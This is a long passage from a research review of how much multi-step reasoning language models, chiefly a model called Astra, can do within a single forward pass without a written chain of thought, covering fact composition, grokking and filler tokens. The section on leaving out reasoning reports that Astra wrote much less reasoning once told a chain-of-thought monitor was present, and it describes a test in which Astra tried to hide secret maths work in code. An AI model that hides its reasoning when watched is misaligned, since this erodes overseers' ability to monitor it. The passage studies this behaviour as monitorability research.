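Subramani says Astra can handle about four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. But the 540 samples cover only those 24 questions, all written by one person, and repeating a question shows only how consistently a model answers it. Subramani filled his main table with prompts he found instructive, and Sol does badly on all of them. He calls the tasks unrealistic and the study less systematic than work on time horizons. The study is better evidence that Astra surpasses Sol than of Astra's exact limit.

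### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

The group that tested Astra on school maths was trying to estimate a general no-CoT horizon from 37 benchmarks. The model gives a short answer on 31 of them and writes something longer, such as code, on the other six. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, including arithmetic, stories about characters with false beliefs, and a lookup task with up to ten hops. It scored 89% on GPQA's graduate science questions, but only 31% on sudoku, 24% on crosswords and 15% on KenKen, a puzzle that combines sudoku with arithmetic.

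The perfect score on ten-hop lookups may not conflict with Subramani's results, because if the links are in the prompt, the model can use the doubling method that Sanford and colleagues studied. This method follows ten links in only about four rounds. It may not work for Subramani's questions, where the model has to recall each fact.

Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours. To measure the uncertainty, the group repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The median estimate was 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit. In 664 of the resamples, the curve was flat, so there was no horizon.

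The difficulty is that a small change in such a shallow curve moves the 50% point by hours. The curve is shallow because Astra solves some long tasks perfectly and fails at some short puzzles, so its success hardly depends on how long a task takes people. The fitted value of $s$ was 0.276. With a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, the formula gives Astra a 16% chance on a task that takes a person 1,000 hours, yet its 80% horizon is only 60 seconds.

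To address this problem, the group added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This made the curve steeper and lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of about 8 minutes to an hour. The group considers 15 to 40 minutes most likely. When it instead left out every benchmark on which Astra's scores hardly varied from question to question, the horizon was 9.2 minutes, but the group thinks this is probably too low because this method removes the tasks that Astra does best.

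A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros. The reader thought, based on the real results, that Astra might well solve at least half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The reader would conclude only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

The group answered that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably score zero on similar but much longer ones. The group also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks. Adding one benchmark with 32-hour tasks lowered the middle estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6. Across all the variations, the middle estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The group acknowledged that the method wasn't very principled and that the real fix would be more benchmarks with longer tasks.

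This answer addresses how many benchmarks to invent and how long their tasks should be, but every variation still assumes that Astra would fail them all. The puzzles support the objection as much as the reply. If Astra fails at KenKen puzzles that take a person less than a minute, the kind of task must matter more than its length, and Astra may be able to do long tasks of other kinds. The assumption also has an odd effect on the 80% horizon, which rises from 60 seconds to 1.5 minutes even though the only change is that Astra has failed ten more benchmarks.

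Separate horizons for each type of task are more informative. The 16 that the group could estimate, one per benchmark, ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. The median was two to three minutes, leaving out the benchmarks that Astra found too easy. For competition mathematics, the estimate was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. AISI's estimate of 30.9 minutes falls within that interval, but both tests may have used problems that Astra had already seen.

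### Why Astra improved so much

Subramani first suspected contamination because he found it hard to see how else a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 could solve half-hour maths problems without writing. He changed his mind after Astra did well on questions he had just made up. This is good evidence that Astra hadn't stored the answers to his questions, but contamination could still have affected the mathematics score, which comes from other problems.

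Results on the test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* are harder to explain by memorisation, because the task needs no knowledge of the world and a tester can produce endless new examples. The model reads a series of small updates to variables, such as adding 3 to $d$ and then adding $a$ to $d$, and has to give the final value of one variable immediately. Astra's 50% horizon on this task was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

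Subramani now leans towards looping, the reported reuse of Astra's layers within a forward pass. An ordinary transformer may retrieve one fact in its early layers and then need a second fact that is also stored there, but by then it has moved past those layers. A second loop would give it another chance to retrieve that fact, and would carry forward a whole hidden state, whereas a written step passes on only one token. Subramani therefore thinks looping may help with chains of facts far more than a comparison of depth suggests.

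The theory of serial depth somewhat supports the idea that a modest increase in depth can have a large effect. In He and colleagues' small transformers, each doubling of the layers let a model follow a list of rearrangements nearly four times as long. A fourfold gain over Sol on variable updates could therefore come from doubling the depth, and doesn't by itself show that hidden information passes between tokens through shared storage. But separate layers would provide the same depth as looped ones. Raschka argues that a larger model would get the same effect as a looped one, with more computation in hidden states and fewer written tokens.

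OpenAI found that Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, for example by writing it in alternating capitals on request. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this difference, and fairly confident that it did not come from any significant direct grading of the chain of thought in training. It also found that the improvement correlates with the gain in no-CoT ability, so the two might have a common cause, in which case looping would be less likely to explain either. But a model that can solve a problem internally is also freer to write whatever the user asks for, so looping could have improved control over the text by raising no-CoT ability. OpenAI hasn't shown how it ruled this out.

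According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's better no-CoT performance to greater intelligence. He objects that this doesn't explain the improvement, because a more intelligent model could do its extra reasoning in writing instead. Something specific must allow more fact lookups and operations within a pass. This is right, but looping isn't the only possible explanation. If a model stores facts in a form that it can retrieve in fewer layers, it can fit more hops into the same number of layers. Better training could do this without a change in design.

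Training data might also have contributed. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improvement in alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but has not linked that data to no-CoT ability. Later stages of training probably matter too, since OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased markedly during reinforcement learning, an increase it had not seen in earlier models.

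GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September, could help separate these explanations. OpenAI trained it with the same types of data and methods as Astra. The card doesn't report its no-CoT horizon, but does report how well it controls its chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about the text 23.2% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If no-CoT ability follows the same pattern, the new training alone gave only a small improvement, and the rest came from Astra's size, its architecture or both. Measuring GPT-6 Sol's no-CoT horizon would test this, though we would also need to know whether the model uses loops.

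On present evidence, contamination can't explain the whole jump, because Astra also improved on invented questions and variable updates. Looping may have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise similar model that doesn't loop, so its effect can't yet be separated from those of size and training.

### Leaving out the reasoning when it is allowed

In normal use, Astra can write out its reasoning up to a set budget, but it often writes little or nothing. In OpenAI's tests, a second model learned less about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought than it did about GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains, more of which were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes this to both a lower propensity and a lower need to put reasoning into words, a distinction made by Korbak and colleagues.

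One experiment shows how easily Astra's propensity to write out its reasoning can change. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a deliberately vulnerable service in a test environment. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack. When OpenAI added to the prompt that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought.

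An attack like this takes many steps, but Astra need not have planned them all in a single forward pass. It writes each command as text and reads the result before writing the next, so it can offload steps to the commands and their results. A monitor that also had access to these actions detected every attack. An empty reasoning section is therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning inside the forward pass when the model uses tools than when it must give a one-word answer.

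Astra still needs written reasoning for harder problems. OpenAI selected maths problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, then asked it to work on one secretly while doing a programming task and to hide the numerical answer in the code. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor that could read everything it wrote always noticed the maths. Astra evidently couldn't do the working in the forward passes that produced the code. Because OpenAI chose problems that Astra needs to write out, the experiment doesn't show how common such problems are.

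## When a model answers at once, has it computed the answer or remembered it?

Astra can't have stored the complete answers to questions that Subramani had just made up. But answering even a new question may not require every step it appears to involve. A correct one-word answer looks the same whether the model worked out the intermediate result, skipped it or guessed.

### Right answers without the middle step

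A model can name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year without working out the year, either by guessing a common answer or by associating her directly with the United States. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence of neurons that encode such direct links between the first and last entities. The model could also recall the answer if it had read this exact question on a trivia site.

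A model can sometimes answer from just part of a name. When asked for the anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, it may go straight from "Washington" to "The Star-Spangled Banner".

Older tests gave models many chances to remember an answer instead of computing it. Yang and colleagues checked Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-hop questions about famous people, against a public training corpus. For 85% of the questions, at least one document contained both the person and the answer. Models may have learned that link directly, so their correct answers are weak evidence that they combined two facts.

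### Filtering questions about real facts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, to exclude these shortcuts. They chose pairs of facts that are each well known but that people rarely combine, such as someone's year of birth and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They dropped questions where another obvious link led to the answer. The Johansson question fails this check because the host country is also her country of birth. Where the bridge entity was a country, they prompted two language models to guess it from only the name of the person or university, and dropped the question if either output was right.

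Yang and colleagues then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora. They kept a question only if no document contained both its first entity and its answer, under any of their alternative names. Companies rarely publish their training data, so this search only approximates what a commercial model was trained on. The strong results for some question types held up when they extended the search to the web through Google.

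The scoring has its own controls. Yang and colleagues counted a two-hop question only if the model answered both single-hop questions correctly. They also asked incomplete versions, such as where the Olympics took place in the year "the person" was born. If the model got both the full question and an incomplete version right, they excluded the question as guessable. They excluded answers that named the bridge entity first, since "1984, United States" contains a written step, and answers that merely listed several candidates. Their measure, latent composability, is

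$$\frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}$$

where $R$ is the set of questions that remain after these exclusions and $C$ is the set of two-hop questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and gets 30 of the two-hop answers right, but ten are guessable and five name the bridge entity. Its latent composability is 15/85, or about 18%, rather than 30%. The measure may be slightly too low, because Yang and colleagues discard guessable questions only when the model got them right, and it may have computed some of those answers.

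They tested 41 models, the newest from 2024. The two best did very well on some questions and badly on most:

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's overall score was 92.8%, so it could combine the facts when allowed to write the bridge entity. The overall scores mostly reflect questions about years, which make up 96% of the dataset. The country scores rest on only 166 questions, 123 of which ask for a national anthem. Still, the shortcuts above don't easily explain success on the country questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models more often encounter facts about countries together, or already combined, during training.

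Scores were about three times as high on a similar mix of questions without the filters or scoring controls. *Opening the Black Box* concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. But the filters also remove many of the entities people write about most, and combining facts about obscure entities may be harder for a model even if it can recall each fact.

The cleanest evidence from real facts comes from OLMo 7B, because its developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues examined 557 saved versions of the model and found 110 suitable questions for which it had learned both facts at some point. It answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those it had learned both facts first. The first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Ordinary pretraining can therefore teach a model to combine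 facts, although this small model seldom did so.

### Facts that nobody has written before

Invented facts can rule out a stored answer, while filters only make shortcuts unlikely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". No earlier text could have linked Russ to Showing, and nothing about his name suggests one invented city over another.

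They fine-tuned four models on questions about the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They kept the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains as a test. The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they used a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open-weight models, the correct answers were also no more probable than answers shuffled at random between questions.

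One possible reason is that the model stored the second fact in earlier layers than the first. A result from layer 20 can't help with a lookup in layer 10 of the same pass. But if the model stored facts at random depths, about half the chains should still work. Balesni and colleagues nevertheless tried to correct the order by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then trained the model to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and accuracy again stayed at chance.

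Putting both facts in the same training document raised accuracy above chance, but Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to link Russ directly to Showing, the kind of shortcut that SOCRATES is designed to exclude. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other chains separated the two facts.

The model also did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts, so that attention could draw on them together. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, that couldn't reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, even though seven short sentences in the prompt contained all the facts they needed.

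The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the statement that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the questions immediately. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the two in nearly a third of the cases where it could have.

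The failure with two invented facts shows that a model can recall two facts and combine them in writing, yet be unable to combine them within a forward pass. Models may still be able to combine facts they learned in pretraining this way. The fine-tuning went through a narrow set of sentences once, and each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact, while pretraining may present a well-known person or country in thousands of different contexts.

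### Memorising first, combining later

Experiments on small models trained from scratch help explain why some facts combine and others don't. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and many two-hop facts that followed from them. After about 14,000 training steps, it reproduced over 99% of its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right. They kept training it for around 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these questions approached 100%. Generalising long after memorising the training data is called grokking.

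Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns to combine facts because this requires storing less than memorising every answer. The training data had 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact available for combination, or about 274,000 two-hop facts in total. Memorising everything would mean storing these as well as the 40,000 single facts, about 314,000 altogether. A model that combines facts needs the 40,000 single facts in its lower layers and, at most, a second copy in its upper layers for the second lookup, so it stores no more than 80,000. Training penalises large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

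If this is right, a higher ratio of two-hop facts to single facts should lead to faster generalisation, and it did. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio made little difference. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished memorising, so the long delay is not essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also finds that late generalisation and the internal two-step procedure can each occur without the other.

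Wang and colleagues had kept 5% of the single facts out of all the two-hop examples, and even after two million training steps the model couldn't combine these facts with one another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the second hop. Their model eventually learned to answer questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, but when the second fact had never appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance.

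They attribute this to how models learn single facts. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers can look up Showing from the written name "Hay", and its upper layers only have to pass the result to the output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the model doesn't identify Hay until its middle layers. The upper layers then have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they never learned to do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up such facts from hidden states, the model did much better on the two-hop questions. Looping the layers also worked, because it sent the intermediate result back through the layers that could already do the lookup.

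This explanation fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. In the successful chains, the invented fact came first and the real one second, so the model may already have used the real fact as a second hop in pretraining. When both facts were invented, the model had never used the second one this way. Training those facts into later layers wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model was still learning them from the written name. One test would be a chain with a real fact first and an invented fact second, which should fail if the explanation is right. The explanation may also account for the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES, if texts describe a country without naming it and then state a fact about it more often than they do this with a year.

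*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with 100,000 invented biographies in ordinary English. Models answered about 97% of single-hop questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76% in GPT-2. For people who never appeared in such statements, accuracy stayed at 1–2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people and not a general way to combine facts. If so, even the 76% may partly reflect memory.

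Many controlled experiments, including Wang and colleagues', train models to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that this difference affects how well models combine facts. They designed looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token. Two of the three variants got almost every new two-hop question right when trained only on answers. When they were trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of the questions, unlike the one that Zhang and colleagues trained. So neither looping nor longer training reliably makes facts combine.

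### What each further hop costs

Models need far more training examples to learn longer chains of relations. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", then tested them on new questions that chained two to four relations. Their larger dataset had 500 entities and 20 relations. They counted a task as learned if accuracy exceeded 80%.

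| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The model's score jumped from 6.3% with one million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues tried only certain amounts of data, so the true minimums may be lower. They describe the growth in required data as exponential, which is reasonable given a tenfold increase per hop, but they tested only three chain lengths.

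Each hop multiplies the number of possible relation combinations by 20. To test whether this was the cause, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. The model still had to combine four facts, but 20,000 examples were now enough. The number of possible combinations therefore matters more than the number of facts in the chain.

The order of training also matters a lot. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the gradual approach, called a curriculum, let the model learn the first lookups in its lower layers and then add later ones in the layers above. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of hops,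 but more slowly.

They also argue that the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of hops. In their trained four-hop model, successive lookups took place in successively higher layers. They support this with a theorem about $k$ hops in a model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, and hidden states of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof puts an upper bound on how much information about the chain of relations the attention heads can carry to the end of the question. It assumes that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity, and it applies only to the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts.

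The bound is linear, but it is very weak for models of realistic size. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem would require a second layer only for chains with more hops than that. The evidence that four hops need several layers therefore comes from the experiments, which show how these models learned to solve the task but not that every model must solve it that way.

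### Controls for a freshly written question

A new test should rule out the shortcuts, and also check that a failure doesn't come from a missing fact.

| What could explain the result | Control | Applied to the Tesla question |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know one of the facts | Ask about each hop separately | Ask for Tesla's age at death, then for element 86 |
| It stored the whole answer | Use new questions and keep them private | Avoid this question, because Greenblatt has published a close variant |
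| It links the first entity directly to the answer | Search for documents that contain both | Search for Tesla together with radon |
| It guesses a common answer | Remove the first entity, and vary it to change the answer | Ask about "a person", then about someone who died at 79, which should give gold |
| It writes the bridge entity | Reject any response that names it | Reject "86, radon" |

Balesni and colleagues used several of these controls when they tested 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions about real facts. They counted a question only if the model knew both facts it depended on, and they excluded questions the model could answer from a partial version. Even with these controls, they did not treat correct answers as proof of reasoning, because the models might have stored the answers. They left out models trained to reason, whose chains of thought they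 couldn't always suppress.

Subramani's element questions pass some of these checks. They are new, and they require a connection between a city and an element that few documents are likely to make. All four versions of the question have the same answer, so if Astra had simply favoured that element, it should have done equally well on all of them. Its accuracy instead fell with each added hop.

As with the question about the drink and its grain, a model may still skip hops, for example by going straight from Einstein to the river, so it may perform fewer lookups than the question has hops. Failures are also ambiguous unless the model can answer each hop separately. If Astra doesn't reliably know which national capital is farthest down the river, a wrong answer to the full question isn't evidence that it can't combine facts.

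Using many starting points would also be more informative, since a single chain may contain an unusually easy or difficult link. But even hundreds of new questions about famous cities and scientists would rely on facts that probably appeared in many combinations in the model's training data. To find out whether a model like Astra can combine facts it has only just learned, someone who can train it would have to train it on invented facts.

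## Do extra tokens help when they carry no content?

A model that fails a multi-hop question may get it right if its prompt also includes a string of meaningless tokens. In Greenblatt's tests, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

### More positions, the same number of layers

Filler positions can work in parallel, so they suit problems that split into independent parts. Suppose a model has a list of ten numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten. The list contains 45 pairs, and 45 filler positions can each add one pair in a single layer. In the next layer, each position searches the list for a third number that completes its sum. In a third layer, the answer position checks whether any position has a match. A longer list needs more filler positions, but the number of layers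 stays at three.

Tracking the five boxes through a list of swaps doesn't split up this way. Even when a model combines the swaps in pairs, each round depends on the results of the one before, and filler adds no rounds. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no polynomial amount of filler lets a model with a fixed number of layers track the boxes through lists of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Their construction assigns one token to each combination of input positions that the problem might refer to, so it uses $n^3$ tokens for triples from a list of $n$ numbers. Each token checks its combination, and attention counts how many succeed. Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as adding width and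 looping as adding depth. A padded transformer whose number of loops grows with $\log n$ can track the boxes, and a long enough chain of thought can do more still, under the usual conjectures. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention, as do their earlier results on chains of thought.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that padding lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't, if its numbers have a constant number of bits. Without padding, circuits of one fixed polynomial size can reproduce such a model, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. They couldn't prove the same for numbers of logarithmic precision, because nobody knows how to show that problems in TC0 need large enough circuits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the main results to other kinds of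 attention and other model widths. But all these theorems allow far more filler than input, so they don't settle whether 300 filler tokens should help a real model.

Filler after the question also gives the model more positions that can see the whole question. Each position in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, so without filler only the last position sees all of it. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of a string of bits. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position see the whole string kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and adding one filler token per bit worked better still. None of the models learned the task from the final answers alone, so London and Kanade also trained them to predict intermediate results. The model without filler had to predict different intermediate results from the others,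 which may explain part of the gap.

### Dots in place of a chain of thought

The best-known early success with filler also depended on special training. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a harder version of the three-number problem, in which each item is a short row of digits and three items must cancel in every column. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on ten million examples. With lists of six items, the models could learn the task with or without filler. With twelve items, a model trained without filler scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many epochs as the model trained with a row of dots before the answer, which scored 100%.

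To test whether the dots contributed to the computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 items and retrained only its last attention layer, with fewer dots each time. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184. This fits the method of adding pairs, since 14 items form 91 pairs, so about half the dots should be enough.

The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples had a chain of thought instead of dots. These chains listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order, so each entry could be computed without the others. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They also tried chains in which each step depended on the results of earlier steps, as people's reasoning usually does. Eight of nine models trained on these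 gained nothing from dots, and the ninth hardly used them. Pfau and colleagues concluded that a general language model would have to learn parallel methods on its own from text that mostly shows serial ones.

### Gains in general models

General models didn't seem to benefit from filler tokens at the time. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced written reasoning with strings of dots, and Pfau and colleagues report that neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 did better with filler than when answering immediately. They warned that this might change with larger models.

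In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that filler tokens can improve a model's accuracy. He had models answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, adding either filler or repeated copies of the problem before the answer. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. Nobody had trained the model on filler for this purpose.

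The gains can be much larger on simpler tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five worked examples that also contained filler. In one task, the models had to find a value such as $3da - 79$ from a short chain of equations such as $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. These steps depend on one another, so filler can also help with serial problems if the chain is short enough for the model's layers.

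Dots, counts and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on a task that combined one fact with an addition, but accuracy was about ten points lower when the counts and alphabets were scrambled. Filler also helped when the model wrote it. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, was told to write only filler and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler.

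In September 2026, the group that had tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks added counts of different lengths after the question. The changes below are in percentage points, on scores the group had corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Without filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
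| Hashing | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Lookups of up to ten hops | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic scheming (numerical answers) | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The gain of 12.4 points in mathematics has a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6. Astra had little room to improve on tests where it was already almost perfect. The loss on the scheming test at 10 tokens is also too large to attribute to chance, though the test has only 106 questions.

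Filler affects other models less predictably. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. The largest gain was 13 points. The paper also tested 17 kinds of filler with Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, and the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. No filler helped on nested arithmetic, which the model rarely got right anyway.

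Better models may therefore be only part of what changed after 2023. In early 2025, Google researchers padded prompts with periods and found no improvement in any of seven models, including DeepSeek V3. They used standard benchmarks and told the models to ignore the periods, whereas Brauer and colleagues used simple calculations and showed the model examples with filler.

### Repeating the problem

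Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) used the periods as a control in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, where the main experiment gave each model the whole prompt twice. With reasoning off, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Since the periods made the prompt just as long and didn't help, length alone can't explain the improvement.

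A second copy of the prompt helps because its tokens can attend to the whole first copy. If a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the model first processes the options without knowing what they answer. In the second copy, it can process them again with the question already in context. Repetition helped more with this order than when the question came first. In the most extreme case, the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, and repeating it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

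*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, but it did not repeat the accompanying text. Repeating only the question adds little when the model has already processed the text.

Repeated copies of a problem contain no intermediate results, but they aren't quite filler because the model can reread the problem in them. Any gain may come from rereading, from the extra token positions, or from both. On competition mathematics, Opus 4.5 did about as well with a sequence of counting numbers as with repeated problems, so rereading probably added little there.

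### Extra computation or a different reading of the prompt

Filler might help even if the model does no useful computation at the filler positions. It could act as a cue that the problem is hard, or make the model more likely to answer in the right format. Filler can also change a model's responses for the worse. With ten worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B normally got about 91% of four-digit multiplications right, but adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model had stopped using the short answer format and started writing at length.

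Astra's loss on the scheming test looks like an effect of this kind, because 10 tokens lowered its score more than 500 did. All the runs with filler also added a line labelled as filler to the prompt and a sentence about it to the instructions. Comparing 10 tokens with 500 should remove the effect of this wording. Astra scored about ten points higher with 500 tokens than with 10, both in mathematics and on the scheming test. The wording may therefore have caused the loss, and the number of tokens may have caused most of the gain in mathematics, although a longer count could also be a stronger cue.

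A better control would leave the prompt unchanged and block the filler positions from attending to the question. The answer position could still attend to the filler, so any cue would remain, but the filler positions would have no information from the question to process. If the gain disappeared, it must have depended on that information reaching those positions. Blocking attention might also damage the model in other ways, so the test should include a comparison in which the filler can attend to the question but not to an irrelevant passage of the same length.

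Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them. The gain on multiplication without worked examples remained, so it can't have come from working on the problem at the filler positions. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or moved the answer to a different position. Their tests on other tasks and kinds of filler showed no single mechanism.

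Placing the filler before the question is a rough version of the same control, because the filler tokens then can't attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from this on their tasks. If filler acted only as a general cue to try harder, it should have helped in either place, although a cue might work better just before the answer.

They also have more direct evidence from activation patching. Suppose one question asks for Tesla's age at death plus 93, and another asks for Mozart's plus 93. While the model answers the Tesla question, the experimenter replaces what it has stored at the filler positions with what it stored there for the Mozart question. If the filler were only a cue, this should make no difference, because the filler text is identical. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of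 possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases and more often gave a third answer.

The filler positions could have held only a copy of the name "Mozart", leaving the answer position to look up the age, but a test with questions that add two facts makes this less likely. Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 filler positions where they could read the first number from the hidden states in at least 15% of examples, and this produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect. The evidence that models compute intermediate results at filler positions is therefore good for these calculations, but it is much weaker for Opus 4.5 and Astra, because outsiders can't edit their hidden states or block their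 attention. Outsiders could still move the count in front of the question, but in the September runs on Astra, it always came after.

### How much credit the written steps deserve

A 500-token chain of thought also gives a model 500 extra positions, so a fair test of its content compares it with filler of about the same length. Astra scored about 89.5% on competition mathematics with 500 counting tokens, up from 77.1% without them. Even if written reasoning raised the score to 100%, filler alone would provide 12.4 of the 22.9 points gained, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole gain to the content of the steps.

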